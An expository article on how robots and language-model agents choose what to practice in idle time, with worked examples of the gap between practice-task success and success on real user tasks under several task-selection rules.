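# Offline self-practice by learning agents and the risk of drift from real tasks

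## What offline self-practice is and where a mismatch with real tasks can arise

*Offline self-practice* is learning in idle time from attempts at tasks that the agent selected or generated. An agent could use this time to work on things it does badly. A household robot might try forty times overnight to set a cup on a narrow shelf. A coding agent, meaning a language model that reads and edits files and runs programs on a user's behalf, might plant bugs in a scratch copy of a program and try to find them while its user is asleep. Practicing then takes little time from other work and keeps no one waiting. But the agent or its designers choose what it practices, and that choice may fit poorly with what people ask for the next day.

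Most of the vocabulary comes from robotics. A *policy* is the rule, usually a trained network, by which an agent picks its actions. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, real or simulated. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Kumar, Silver and colleagues, 2024) divides a robot's day into *task time*, when it works on tasks people give it, and *free time*, when it has none and may practice. The robot in the experiments had a library of *skills*, reusable pieces of behavior such as picking, placing or sweeping, each with a condition for starting it and a test of whether it worked. The skills stayed fixed, and practice changed only the policies that chose their settings, such as where to grip an object or how fast to sweep. A full run of practice took one to three hours, short enough to fit into a night.

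*Competence* is the probability that a skill succeeds when the agent uses it in a situation where the skill can be started. A robot that grasps a ball from the floor in 80% of its tries has a competence of 0.8 at that skill. Competence depends on the situations as well as the policy, so a robot that practices on open floor and later meets the ball under a chair may be less competent in use than in practice. If a task needs five skills in a row, each with a competence of 0.9, and the outcomes are independent, the plan succeeds without a retry only 59% of the time. Kumar and colleagues multiply competences in the same way, but concede that outcomes are not always independent, because a bad grip on an object can spoil the later attempt to put it down.

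An agent can practice without retraining a network. In *PREPING* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes tasks for itself in an unfamiliar software environment, attempts them, and turns the attempts into written guidance that it reads when it is given real tasks. The robot system in *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) revises a library of skill programs and the instructions for using them. Both systems leave the underlying model's weights unchanged, but the agent acts differently afterwards, which counts here as a change of policy.

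### Other uses of idle time

Some systems use idle time to compute ahead. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) have a model work out likely useful answers about a document before the user asks anything, and *IdleSpec* (2026) describes an agent that drafts plans while it waits for a tool to return a result. Other systems reorganize their stored memory, as in the "dreaming" feature described in Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), which reviews past sessions on a schedule. Neither activity requires the agent to attempt a practice task and learn from the outcome. But "dreaming" can also refer to practice. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) use the word for a phase in which a model trains on data it generated itself.

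Real systems can blur these distinctions. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session by an agent that operates a personal computer and starts work when its user has been away for more than thirty minutes. Over about fifteen rounds, the agent checked the machine's network ports, found a stock-trading program holding 939 of them at 3 a.m., audited the installed Python packages and wrote several small monitoring scripts. This was mostly housekeeping, perhaps useful, and little of it was practice on a weak skill.

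In self-practice, an agent makes fresh attempts at tasks, and "offline" means only that it makes them away from users. The word has a different meaning in *offline reinforcement learning*. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by rewarding actions that turn out well, and the offline form does so using only a fixed log of past actions and their results. This matters because a practicing agent's data change whenever its policy or its way of selecting tasks changes, while the frequencies in a fixed log stay as recorded.

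The basic methods date from around 1990. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, described *experience replay*, in which an agent stores its past experiences and repeatedly presents them to its learning algorithm. Richard Sutton's Dyna programs learned a *world model*, which predicts what the environment does after an action, and took imagined steps in it between real ones. In the maze experiments in Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, the program took 0, 10 or 100 imagined steps for each real one; with 100, it generally had the shortest route by its fourth trip. When Sutton blocked that route and opened a longer one, one version of Dyna earned almost no further reward, while two others found the detour after about 800 steps. Lin similarly warned that replayed experiences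 may become irrelevant or harmful if the laws of the environment change. Too much repetition also does harm, because an agent that keeps replaying one lucky escape will come to treat an action that usually ends badly as safe. Lin also objected that Dyna began its imagined steps from random situations, including some "that will never happen in the real world at all", and proposed starting only from situations the agent had visited. This limits how much the agent can imagine, but it was an early attempt to keep practice close to real tasks.

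### Success in practice and success in use

A little arithmetic makes Lin's objection exact. Sort tasks into types, and let p_i be the share of type i in real use and q_i its share in practice. The full set of shares p is the *deployment distribution*, and q is the *practice distribution*. If s_i is the current policy's success rate on type i, then

J_p = p_1 s_1 + p_2 s_2 + …

J_q = q_1 s_1 + q_2 s_2 + …

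People want high average success in use, J_p, but practice raises J_q, the average success on practice tasks. Kumar and colleagues give their robot a J_p objective, an average over the tasks people give it, which they estimate from the tasks it has received so far. Wang and colleagues measure a J_q, their robot's average success over 22 equally weighted practice tasks. On fresh starting positions for those tasks, success rose from 28.6% after one round of practice to 95.0% after fifteen. Each task counts for 1/22 of that average, regardless of how often a household or a warehouse would need it.

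How far apart can the two scores be? Subtracting one from the other leaves the sum of (p_i − q_i)s_i. Types that are more common in use than in practice contribute positive terms, and types that are more common in practice contribute negative ones. Since no success rate exceeds 1, neither group can contribute more than its total difference in frequency, and this total is the same for both groups because p and q each sum to 1. It is the *total variation distance* between the distributions, half the sum of the absolute differences:

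|J_p − J_q| ≤ ½ (|p_1 − q_1| + |p_2 − q_2| + …)

The distance is also the fraction of practice one would have to move to other task types to make q equal to p. The two scores are equal when the distance is zero, but when it is near 1, a practice score gives almost no information about performance in use.

Suppose 70% of the requests to a household robot are for clearing a table, 20% for loading a dishwasher and 10% for folding laundry. The robot is worst at folding, so it spends 70% of its practice on folding and only 10% on clearing.

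| Task | Share of use (p) | Share of practice (q) | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing a table | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Loading a dishwasher | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Folding laundry | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The practice score doubles from 0.35 to 0.70, while success in use falls from 0.77 to 0.76. Folding improves by fifty points but makes up only a tenth of requests, so it raises success in use by only 0.05. The dishwasher adds 0.01. Clearing tables gets ten points worse, which lowers success in use by 0.07.

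The total variation distance here is 0.6, and the two scores differ by less than that, by 0.42 before practice and 0.06 after. The gap shrank even though the robot got slightly worse at its job, so a small gap is not evidence that practice helped. Comparing the changes in the scores is more informative. The changes in J_q and J_p can differ by at most the total variation distance times the spread between the largest and smallest change in any success rate. In this example the spread is 0.6 (from a loss of 0.1 to a gain of 0.5), so the limit is 0.36. The actual difference equals this limit, since J_q, the score in practice, rose by 0.35 and J_p, the score in use, fell by 0.01.

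Mismatched practice need not do harm. J_p can fall only if success on some type of task falls. Had the robot kept its 0.9 success rate on clearing tables, the same lopsided practice would have raised its success rate in use to 0.83, and the mismatch would only have wasted some hours. The results from Choi and colleagues are encouraging because their agent practices before it has seen any user tasks, so it has no direct information about p. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated phone and web applications, it scored 70.2 on average, compared with 53.1 for the same model without practice and 71.3 for an agent that built its notes from the benchmark's own tasks as they arrived.

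### Where a mismatch can enter

A mismatch can arise from the mix of tasks, the behavior of the practice environment, or the feedback the agent gets on whether an attempt succeeded.

p and q describe this mix. Any difference between them is a *distribution shift*, and a shift that grows over successive rounds of practice is *drift*. Rules for selecting practice tasks often leave out p. In *What to Practice Next?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate a language-model agent's proficiency in several dimensions from its successes and failures, then favor tasks likely to bring progress where it is weakest. This is a *curriculum*, a rule that changes which tasks the learner practices as it improves. It beat uniform selection in all six settings they tried, by 0.93 to 13.18 percentage points. However, the formula has no term for how often people need each ability, and the tests used other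 tasks from the same two benchmarks, so they could not show what happens when people need some abilities much more often than others.

The idle-time planner in *GenericAgent* scores possible projects by how thinly the agent's skills cover an area, how often the agent has used a skill, how useful the project seems and how novel it is. The usage count starts with a fifth of the weight. It also rises when the agent completes an idle-time project, so a skill the agent worked on last week can appear to be in greater demand this week. This feedback loop could cause drift, but whether it does in practice is unknown. The planner has a correction step that lowers the weight of a criterion when highly rated projects get little use within 30 days. The designers call this step preliminary and do not yet have the long-term data to show that it works.

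The bound above covers only differences in the mix of tasks. It assumes that a policy's success rate on each type of task is the same during practice as in use. Where the rates differ, the recorded practice score can differ from the success rate in use by as much as the total variation distance plus the average error in the success rates, weighted by q. The practice environment can cause such errors because simulated objects may slide or bend differently from real ones, and a learned world model adds its own prediction errors. A reconstruction can also leave out part of the job. For example, Wang and colleagues turned a recorded task of organizing sunglasses into one of closing a case that is already open and loaded. After calibration to the hardware, their system succeeded in all 30 physical trials, ten on each of three tasks. This is good evidence that those three skills transfer, but it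 is too small a sample to show much about a collection of 22.

The success signal can be wrong even when the task and the environment are right. A camera check may accept a cup that stands half off the shelf. If a check accepts every success but also one failure in five, a true success rate of 0.5 is measured as 0.6, and further practice may teach the robot to produce more of the failures that the check accepts. Kumar and colleagues found successes recorded as failures and failures recorded as successes in their robot's records, because of noise in perception and control. Wang and colleagues had people inspect each task's checking program before practice began. Choi and colleagues use another language-model module to judge whether a task was feasible and whether the attempt completed it. This is closer to practice with *self-generated labels*, which are answers or scores that a model produces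 itself and then learns from as if they were correct. The usual remedy is *grounding*, which means tying practice to something outside the model, such as real logs, documents, a program that checks answers, or known frequencies of use.

Training a network on new material can also make it lose earlier skills, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. This happens because, as Lin noted in 1992, adjusting a network for one situation also changes its output for many others. It can happen even when the mix of practice tasks matches p exactly. A robot that practices clearing tables for most of the week and folding laundry on the last night could match p over the week and still begin the next one worse at clearing tables. Skills stored as code have a similar problem, since a revision that fixes one task can break another. Wang and colleagues therefore keep a revision only if the average over all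 practice tasks rises and no task loses more than one success in five. The laundry-folding robot would pass this test because its equal-weight average rises from 0.57 to 0.72 and its largest loss is ten points, but that loss is on the task people ask for most.

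## How a robot chooses which skill to practice in its free time

A robot with one free night cannot practice everything, so it needs a rule for choosing. The obvious rule, which Kumar and colleagues call *Fail Focus*, is to practice the skill that fails most often. The laundry-folding robot roughly followed this rule and got slightly worse at its job. Kumar and colleagues object that the weakest skill may be impossible to improve, or may hardly matter for the tasks people give the robot.

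Their Ball-Ring environment contains a skill that practice can't improve. The robot has to leave a ball on a slanted table, but the ball rolls off wherever the robot places it directly on the surface. The robot can succeed by putting a ring on the rough left side of the table and then placing the ball inside it. Because the competence of placing the ball directly on the table stays at zero, a robot that follows Fail Focus will keep practicing that skill. Light Switch, a row of 25 rooms with a lamp in the last one, also includes an impossible skill, which is jumping straight to the lamp. Impossible skills don't fully explain the problem with Fail Focus, because even in Cleanup Playroom, which has none, it learned more slowly than a rule that took the robot's tasks into account.

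A softer version of the rule can work well. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, had a robot arm practice eight tabletop tasks, such as opening a drawer or hanging a mug on a stand. The tasks come in pairs that undo each other, so the end of one attempt can serve as the start of another. The robot tracks each task's success rate over the last 20 attempts and weights the task by one minus that rate, with a small minimum so that no task drops out of practice. It then picks the next task at random, in proportion to the weights, from those possible in the current scene. A task with a success rate of 0.3 gets seven times the weight of one with a rate of 0.9. Over five runs, average success in human-scored tests rose from 55% to 71.9%. Improvement was much slower without the weighting. In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts, and people had to rearrange the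 scene 30 times to keep it going.

Choosing tasks by weakness worked well here because Fang and colleagues picked the eight tasks in advance, the robot could already do them some of the time, and the final score counted all eight equally. Suppose the robot also had a ninth task that it could always attempt but never complete. That task's share of the practice would grow as the robot got better at the others. Once the other eight reached a success rate of 0.9, their weights would add up to 0.8, while the impossible task would still have a weight of 1 and take 56% of the practice.

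A robot can also look for weaknesses only within tasks worth practicing. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) proposes a robot that picks a task with a high reward and a large gap between its current success and the success it could reach, then practices the weakest step of that task. Identifying that step takes care, because a failure at one step may come from the step before it. The success a robot could reach is also hard to know, and researchers have mostly tried to infer it from how the robot's competence has been changing.

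### Competence progress

Stout and Barto (2010), in *Competence progress intrinsic motivation*, described an agent that practices skills it can improve and ignores those it has already learned or that are too difficult for now. In a simple test domain, it became competent faster than a naive agent. *Competence progress* is the change in competence over recent attempts. It is close to zero for a skill that always works or never works, so a robot that follows it would soon leave the ball and the slanted table alone.

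Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, applied the idea to continuous ranges of goals, such as all the points a robot's hand might reach. Their program divides the range into regions and scores each attempt by how close it came to its goal. For each region, it compares the older half of the last ζ scores with the newer half:

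interest = |sum of older scores − sum of newer scores| / ζ

The robot draws 70% of its goals from regions, favoring those of high interest, and picks another 20% from anywhere. For the remaining 10%, it again favors an interesting region but practices near the goal on which it did worst. Baranes and Oudeyer argue that a robot that seeks out its largest errors or greatest uncertainty can get stuck on things it cannot learn, for instance because the outcome depends on something it cannot observe. They tested their method on an arm, a four-legged walker and an arm with a fishing rod, and found it more efficient than choosing goals at random.

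Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, used a similar rule for a simulated arm with four families of goals: reaching, pushing, picking and placing, and stacking. About a tenth of the arm's episodes are self-tests. Its learning progress on family i, LP_i, is its success rate over the latest batch of self-tests minus its rate over the batch before. With N families, the chance of practicing family i is

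P_i = ε/N + (1 − ε) |LP_i| / (|LP_1| + … + |LP_N|)

where ε is the fraction of choices that the program makes at random. Because the formula uses the absolute value of LP_i, a fall in competence attracts practice as strongly as a rise. In one run, success at picking and placing dropped after about 80,000 episodes, and the program moved practice back to it. In another test, Colas and colleagues made the arm perceive one of its cubes slightly out of place. The arm regained 95% of its earlier performance after 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for an arm that chose at random. They also added four or seven families of impossible goals with cubes that lay out of reach, and the advantage over random choice grew with the number of these distractions.

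A short record of successes and failures is a noisy measure of progress. Suppose a skill works half the time and cannot get better. If the robot compares two batches of ten attempts, chance alone gives the difference between their success rates a standard deviation of 0.22. Because the measure uses the absolute value of that difference, a drop caused by bad luck counts as progress just as a rise caused by good luck does. Longer batches reduce the noise but make the measure slower to react. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that their arm sometimes kept practicing goals it had already mastered because its moving averages lagged.

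Neither formula contains the deployment distribution p, so a robot might make excellent progress at stacking cubes in a house where nobody needs cubes stacked. Colas and colleagues scored their arm on random goals from the learnable families, so their tests could not show this problem. As Kumar and colleagues point out, this line of work was about agents that do not know what tasks they will face, and it is sensible for such agents to pursue progress. A household robot, however, has some evidence about its future tasks from the ones people keep giving it.

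### Estimate, Extrapolate, Situate

Kumar and colleagues propose a method called *Estimate, Extrapolate, Situate* (EES) for choosing which skill to practice. During free time, the robot selects a skill, carries out a plan to reach a state where the skill can start, tries it once, records the result and selects again. To select a skill, it estimates how competent it is at each one now, extrapolates how competent it would be after one more attempt, and works out how much that improvement would help with the tasks people give it.

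The robot estimates its competence at each skill from its successes and failures. It treats each attempt as a Bernoulli trial, a coin toss that succeeds with probability c, and describes its uncertainty about c with a Beta distribution. This is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). The distribution is easy to update because each success adds 1 to a and each failure adds 1 to b. Every skill starts at Beta(10, 1), with a mean of 0.91. Ten failures in a row turn this into Beta(10, 11), with a mean of 0.48. Because of this optimistic start, the robot tries each skill a fair number of times before giving up on it.

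The policy changes as the robot learns, so old results gradually stop reflecting how well it works. Kumar and colleagues divide practice into *learning cycles*, the periods between policy updates, and estimate a separate competence for each. They exclude the half of practice attempts in which the robot explores by ignoring what it has learned and drawing settings, such as a grip or a sweeping speed, from the broad range it started with. The success rate of these attempts is weak evidence of how well the learned policy works.

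The robot extrapolates by adding the largest recent change in competence to its current estimate, up to a maximum of 1. If its competence was 0.50 and 0.60 in the last two cycles and is 0.62 now, the forecast is 0.72. A skill that has stayed at zero gets a forecast of zero, which deals with the ball on the slanted table. Kumar and colleagues call this approach "quite naive" because it ignores how many attempts each cycle contained. They also tried fitting a learning curve that levels off, but the simple rule did at least as well in early experiments. As printed, their formula uses the size of the change between two recent cycles regardless of direction, so a fall of 0.10 raises the forecast as much as a rise of 0.10. A skill that has just become worse would then look promising, much as it does under Colas and colleagues' rule, which uses the absolute value.

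The last step brings in the tasks. For each goal in its record, the robot uses a standard planning program to find a sequence of skills that reaches the goal. If outcomes are independent, the plan succeeds with probability c_1 × c_2 × … × c_n. Planning programs normally minimize a sum of costs, so Kumar and colleagues give each skill a cost of −log(c). The costs then add up to the negative logarithm of the product:

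−log(c_1) − log(c_2) − … − log(c_n) = −log(c_1 × c_2 × … × c_n)

This makes the lowest-cost plan the one most likely to succeed. A skill that always works has a cost of 0, one with a competence of 0.5 has a cost of 0.69, and the cost grows without limit as competence approaches zero. A plan with two steps at 0.9 has a total cost of 0.21, so the robot prefers it to a single step at 0.5. For the same reason, the robot in Ball-Ring eventually stops planning to put the ball directly on the table and goes to get the ring.

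To judge a skill, the robot replaces that skill's current competence with the level forecast after a little practice and leaves its other skills unchanged. It then plans again for every recorded goal and averages the success probabilities. It practices the skill that gives the highest average. Because the robot makes new plans each time, it can choose a skill that its current plans don't use if a little practice would make a better plan possible.

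In a hypothetical case, a robot can practice skill A or skill B, and every other step in its plans always works. Five percent of tasks need A, and one more attempt would raise the robot's competence at A from 0.20 to 0.30. Eighty percent need B, and one more attempt would raise its competence at B from 0.70 to 0.75.

Gain from practicing A: 0.05 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.005

Gain from practicing B: 0.80 × (0.75 − 0.70) = 0.04

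Practicing B is eight times as valuable as practicing A. Fail Focus would still choose A because its success rate is lower, at 0.2 compared with 0.7 for B. A robot that follows competence progress would also choose A, which improves by ten points while B improves by five. Practicing A would be as valuable as practicing B if 40% of tasks needed A.

The factors 0.05 and 0.80 come from p, and the average that the robot maximizes is an estimate of J_p, its success in use. This ties practice to deployment without making the practice distribution q equal to p. At this point in the example, the robot practices only B, although one task in twenty needs A. As competence at B approaches its ceiling, the forecast gains shrink, and the robot starts practicing A when another attempt at B would add less than about 0.6 percentage points to B's competence.

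### The record of goals is only a sample

To save computing time, Kumar and colleagues' program estimates p from only the ten most recent goals. After a dinner party, all ten may involve dishes. Even if 5% of goals need skill A, there is a 60% chance that none of the last ten did, in which case the robot will assign no value to practicing A.

The record is also biased toward difficult jobs, because whenever a skill fails during a task, the robot makes a new plan and the program stores the goal again. Suppose two jobs are equally common, but the robot always completes one on the first try and needs an average of three new plans for the other. The difficult job then makes up 80% of the entries. This partly restores the weakest-first rule, but only for jobs that people have asked for.

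In a real household, people may also stop asking for a job that the robot does badly, and the record would then make it look as if nobody wants it done. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the mix of tasks stays the same over time. A longer record would reduce sampling error but be slower to reflect a real change in what people want.

### Testing EES

Kumar and colleagues compared EES with seven other approaches in their three simulated environments, running each with ten random seeds. One was Fail Focus, and three others practiced the skill with the largest forecast gain in competence, the least-practiced skill, or a random skill from the plans for earlier tasks. The remaining three repeated whole earlier tasks, executed random skills without planning, or learned everything by reinforcement learning. After every period of free time, the robot tried ten test tasks from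 new starting positions. EES needed the fewest practice steps to learn in all three environments.

Two of these comparisons are the most informative about p. Choosing skills by forecast gain in competence is EES without its last step. It did about as well as Fail Focus but worse than EES, so knowing the tasks helped. Repeating earlier tasks draws practice directly from the record of goals and is the closest of the seven to setting q equal to p. It did poorly, probably because a robot repeating a whole task spends many of its attempts on skills that already work. Copying the deployment distribution is therefore not enough to make practice efficient. Its frequencies are more useful as weights on the gain each skill could still make.

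Another test changed the tasks directly. When the goal was to put two toys into a bin, the simulated robot chose to practice sweeping 110.2 times on average and never practiced dropping a toy into the bin. When the goal was a single toy, it practiced dropping 305.9 times and never practiced sweeping. This makes sense because one sweep can deal with two toys, while a single toy is easier to pick up and drop. The robot did not adjust completely, since it still practiced picking up the brush 88.4 times, down from 217.1, although it does not need a brush to drop a toy.

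Each environment had essentially one goal at a time, so the experiments show that EES can ignore skills that are not needed for its current job. They do not show how well it divides practice among many jobs that come up at different rates, as in the example with A and B, or how much worse it does when ten recorded tasks misrepresent the mix of jobs.

Kumar and colleagues ran their hardware experiments on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. They ran five independent trials in each of two environments, with three test tasks per trial, so each average below covers 15 attempts.

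| Skill executions | Ball-Ring | Cleanup Playroom |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 120 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| 240 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

The improvement in Ball-Ring is large enough to be convincing even with so few tests. In Cleanup Playroom, one robot already solved all three tasks before it practiced, and another went from three out of three after 120 executions to two out of three after 240. Only EES ran on the real robot, so the evidence that it beats other rules comes from simulation.

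EES also relied on Kumar and colleagues to supply the skills, the descriptions that the planning program needs and, for several skills, a short list of the measurements that matter. Without those hand-picked measurements, the robot had not improved meaningfully after 2,000 steps in the simulated Cleanup Playroom, so a good rule for selecting practice is of little use if the robot cannot learn from that practice.

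### What EES assumes

The calculation requires that a skill be equally likely to succeed from every state in which it can start. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) describes a case where this was false, using a home-built arm that moves a cube from a table to a tray and back. The arm's policy for placing the cube succeeded in all ten trials when a person set up the start. When the arm practiced by itself, the same policy failed all five times, because each attempt began wherever the last one had ended. Returning the arm to a fixed pose between attempts removed that problem, but in later sessions placing still succeeded in only 28 of 47 attempts. With EES, a robot that practices from easier starting states than it faces in its real tasks may stop practicing a skill too early.

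Kumar and colleagues also assume that the robot can always reach a state where it can practice, so it never gets permanently stuck. The broad range of settings it starts with must also contain good ones, because the robot never searches outside that range.

The forecast assumes that practice never lowers competence, which is the assumption most relevant to drift. Kumar and colleagues know this can be false, but they build it in because a robot that expected practice to make a skill worse would avoid the skill and never collect the data that might prove the forecast wrong. The calculation for each skill also holds all other skills fixed. But in their system, related skills share a neural network, so practice at placing the ring on the floor also changes how the robot places the ball on a table. Success in the simulated Ball-Ring task reached 100% with the full system, but only about 50% without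 this sharing. If practicing one skill damages a related one, however, the robot detects the damage only afterwards, when its competence estimate for the related skill falls.

### Planning for a known amount of free time

EES looks only one practice attempt ahead. *Deliberate Practice* (Vats, Harithas and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which this goes badly wrong. A robot can reach one goal, worth a reward of 1, with skill 1, and another, worth 4, by using skill 2 and then skill 3. Each skill starts at a competence of 0.1 and gains 0.1 per practice attempt, and the robot has 20 attempts.

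At the start, skill 1 has an expected reward of 0.1, and the longer route has 0.1 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.04. One attempt at skill 1 raises its expected reward to 0.2. One attempt at skill 2 or skill 3 raises the longer route's to 0.08, which is still below skill 1's current 0.1. A robot that looks one attempt ahead therefore keeps practicing skill 1 until it masters it after nine attempts and earns 1. If it had practiced skills 2 and 3 nine times each, it would have mastered both and would earn 4, with two attempts left over.

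After its first nine attempts, the greedy robot has 11 left, enough to raise skills 2 and 3 to 0.7 and 0.6, for an expected reward of 1.68. But the first few of these attempts wouldn't increase the expected reward, because the robot would keep using skill 1 until the longer route became better. A rule based only on the benefit of the next attempt therefore gives the robot no reason to start practicing skills 2 and 3.

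How much free time the robot has decides which plan is better:

| Attempts available | Expected reward, all on skill 1 | Expected reward, split between skills 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 18 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Vats and colleagues' method, also called Deliberate Practice, divides a fixed number of attempts among the skills all at once. To do this, it needs to forecast competence after any number of attempts, not just one. The forecast is usually current competence plus the gain per attempt times the number of attempts, capped at 1. The robot starts with a rough guess of the gain for each skill and updates it with a running average of the improvements it observes.

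The difficulty is that the best way to divide the practice depends on which plan the robot will use afterwards, and the best plan depends on how the robot has practiced. Vats and colleagues solve for both together. Let b_u be the number of practice attempts for skill u, B the total available, r(s, u) the reward for using skill u in state s, and μ(s, u) the expected number of times the robot will do so, with later uses counting slightly less. The program chooses all the b's and μ's to

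maximize the sum of r(s, u) × μ(s, u), subject to b_1 + b_2 + … ≤ B

Further constraints ensure that the robot leaves a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there. Because it reaches the next state only when a skill succeeds, the expected number of arrivals is the number of times it uses the skill multiplied by the skill's competence after practice. Both are unknown. Their product is *bilinear*, meaning that it is linear in each when the other is fixed, which gives the *bilinear program* its name. Such problems can have many solutions that are far from the best but that no small change improves. The solver therefore divides the range of possible values into pieces, calculates an upper limit on the reward in each, and discards pieces that cannot beat the best solution found so far.

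Vats and colleagues prove that the result is the best possible division of the practice time, assuming the forecasts are accurate. If skills 2 and 3 gained only 0.03 per attempt, 20 attempts would bring each to 0.4 and the expected reward to 0.64, which is less than the greedy robot's 1. The robot revises its forecasts as it practices, but it may use up much of its time before it corrects them. Vats and colleagues warn that optimistic forecasts can lead a robot to pursue plans it has no time to learn, and they suggest starting with conservative forecasts.

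Deliberate Practice also depends on the robot getting as much free time as it planned for, because the robot masters each skill in its plan before starting the next. In the example, if the owner comes home after nine attempts, the robot has mastered skill 2 but not started skill 3, and its expected reward is 0.4. The greedy robot's expected reward would be 1 by then, and Deliberate Practice overtakes it only at the eleventh attempt. A robot with unpredictable free time might do better to plan with a cautious estimate of it.

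### Tests of Deliberate Practice

In the main simulation, a robot arm clears a table by putting an object into one of three drawers, earning a reward of 1 for the top drawer, 2 for the middle and 4 for the bottom. The lower drawers are harder because the robot must first learn to close the ones above. With a budget of 100 practice episodes, Deliberate Practice taught the robot to use the top drawer. With 150 episodes it targeted the middle drawer, and with 250 it targeted the bottom drawer. The other rules, including EES, practiced the easiest plan whatever the budget. Averaged over five seeds, all the rules performed similarly at 100 episodes, but Deliberate Practice was clearly ahead at 150 and 250.

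In a harder version with four objects, 22 skills and plans of up to ten steps, practicing skills at random beat EES. If two skills in a plan both have a competence of zero, improving either one alone leaves the plan's chance of success at zero. EES then forecasts no gain from any skill and has no basis for choosing one, while random practice at least improves some of them. Random practice was set up differently in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, where the random robot solved no test tasks. Their robot executed random skills without planning, whereas the one in this test chose among the skills it could reach. An optimistic starting estimate makes EES's problem less severe, since ten skills at 0.91 give a plan a 39% chance of success, and improving any one of them raises that estimate. Deliberate Practice avoids the problem by considering many attempts together. It took up to six minutes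 to find the best division of practice in this environment, which is short compared with a night of practice but could become a limit with many more skills.

Vats and colleagues also had a real two-armed robot learn to make breakfast. It could toast bread, for a reward of 1, or heat oatmeal in a microwave, for a reward of 2. The robot already knew how to pick up and place things, so toast required practice at only one skill, starting the toaster, while oatmeal required two, opening and closing the microwave door. It learned to make toast when given 30 episodes and oatmeal when given 60. The robot tries six settings of a skill before each adjustment, so 30 episodes allow only five adjustments, and concentrating them on one skill was reasonable.

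The breakfast problem doesn't represent how often people want each dish. Suppose they ask for toast on nine mornings out of ten and oatmeal on the other. A robot that has mastered only toast earns an average of 0.9 per morning, and one that has mastered only oatmeal earns 0.2. With 60 episodes, the program would still choose oatmeal unless its designers put these frequencies into the rewards. Vats and colleagues leave practice across several tasks to future work. For now, EES is more closely connected to p, but Deliberate Practice makes better use of a long night of practice.

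### The cost of an attempt

Both methods count practice in attempts. In a simulator that may be good enough, because a failed attempt uses only computing time. On Telrandhe and Sharma's arm, a successful attempt in the first unattended session took between 18 and 40 seconds, while one that ran to the time limit took 48. Failures took up 56% of the time the arm spent executing its policies. Near the end, the arm twice hovered a centimeter or two above the cube without grasping it, and its simple scheduling rule would have had it repeat the same attempt indefinitely.

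EES also ignores how many skills the robot must execute before it can practice the chosen one. In Cleanup Playroom, the robot may have to execute a chain of up to 19 skills to practice a single sweep. If that sweep raised expected success by 0.04 and a drop that needs no preparation raised it by 0.01, EES would choose the sweep, even though the sweep would add only 0.002 per skill executed, compared with 0.01 for the drop. The robot also records its attempts at the preparatory skills and can learn from them, but the selection rule does not take this into account.

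Telrandhe and Sharma propose subtracting the cost from the gain:

value of an attempt = G − (λ_t t + λ_d d + λ_h h)

G is the gain in competence, t is the time, d is the distance the joints travel (a rough measure of wear), and h is the number of times a person has to help. The owner sets the weights λ. An owner who sleeps next door to the robot, for example, might give h a very large weight to avoid being woken up to help.

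So far they have measured how much time practice takes but have not used those measurements to choose what to practice. Over five sessions and 51 minutes of robot time, they compared a rule that keeps trying whichever task is possible with one that asks for help after two failures in a row. Asking for help saved no time. The arm succeeded in 66% of its attempts under the rule that asks for help and 79% under the rule that keeps trying, a difference that could easily be chance with so few sessions. Help may have been of little use because a failure did not make the next attempt much less likely to succeed. In the logs, placing the cube worked in 8 of 13 attempts that directly followed a failed one, about the same rate as overall. Under both rules, the robot spent about a quarter of its time returning to its starting pose and checking the result, which a count of attempts does not include.

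When Telrandhe and Sharma replayed the logs with a rule that weighs costs, the rule never selected a request for help at any of the costs they tried. That was sensible for this arm, because a fresh start brought no benefit. But the arm's policies were frozen, so G was zero for every attempt, and no physical robot has yet used this formula to choose what to learn.

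## How a language model finds its weak spots and writes practice tasks for them

EES, the rule that chooses practice for a robot, uses a short list of skills and a record of successes and failures for each. A language-model agent usually has no such list. People make requests in their own words, and often nothing checks whether the result was right. Before the agent can practice, it has to identify the kinds of requests it handles badly and write new tasks of those kinds.

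The model's uncertainty about its output is the sign of a weak spot that takes the least computing to obtain. The model can generate a confidence rating in words, or a program can read the uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. Measuring disagreement among repeated attempts takes more computing. A model that calls three different functions in five attempts at the same request probably hasn't learned which one is right. Neither signal requires a correct answer to compare with, but both can miss a systematic mistake. A model that always reads 03/04 as March 4, when its user means April 3, may do so with high confidence and no disagreement among attempts.

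Measuring the success rate would reveal this mistake, but that requires a check, such as a program's tests, and enough attempts to average out luck. A success rate can also miss weaknesses that don't lead to failure. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could tell when they needed a tool. Qwen3-max passed 96% of the tasks that require no tools, but scored only 15.5 out of 100 for recognizing that it needed none and acting accordingly.

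Logged failures come from real requests, so they also reflect what people want. If the log records every failure, type i's share of it is proportional to p_i(1 − s_i), its frequency in use times its failure rate. In the earlier household robot example, the failures logged before practice would be about 30% clearing tables, 35% loading the dishwasher and 35% folding laundry. The total variation distance between this mix and real use is 0.4, compared with 0.6 for the schedule that was mostly folding.

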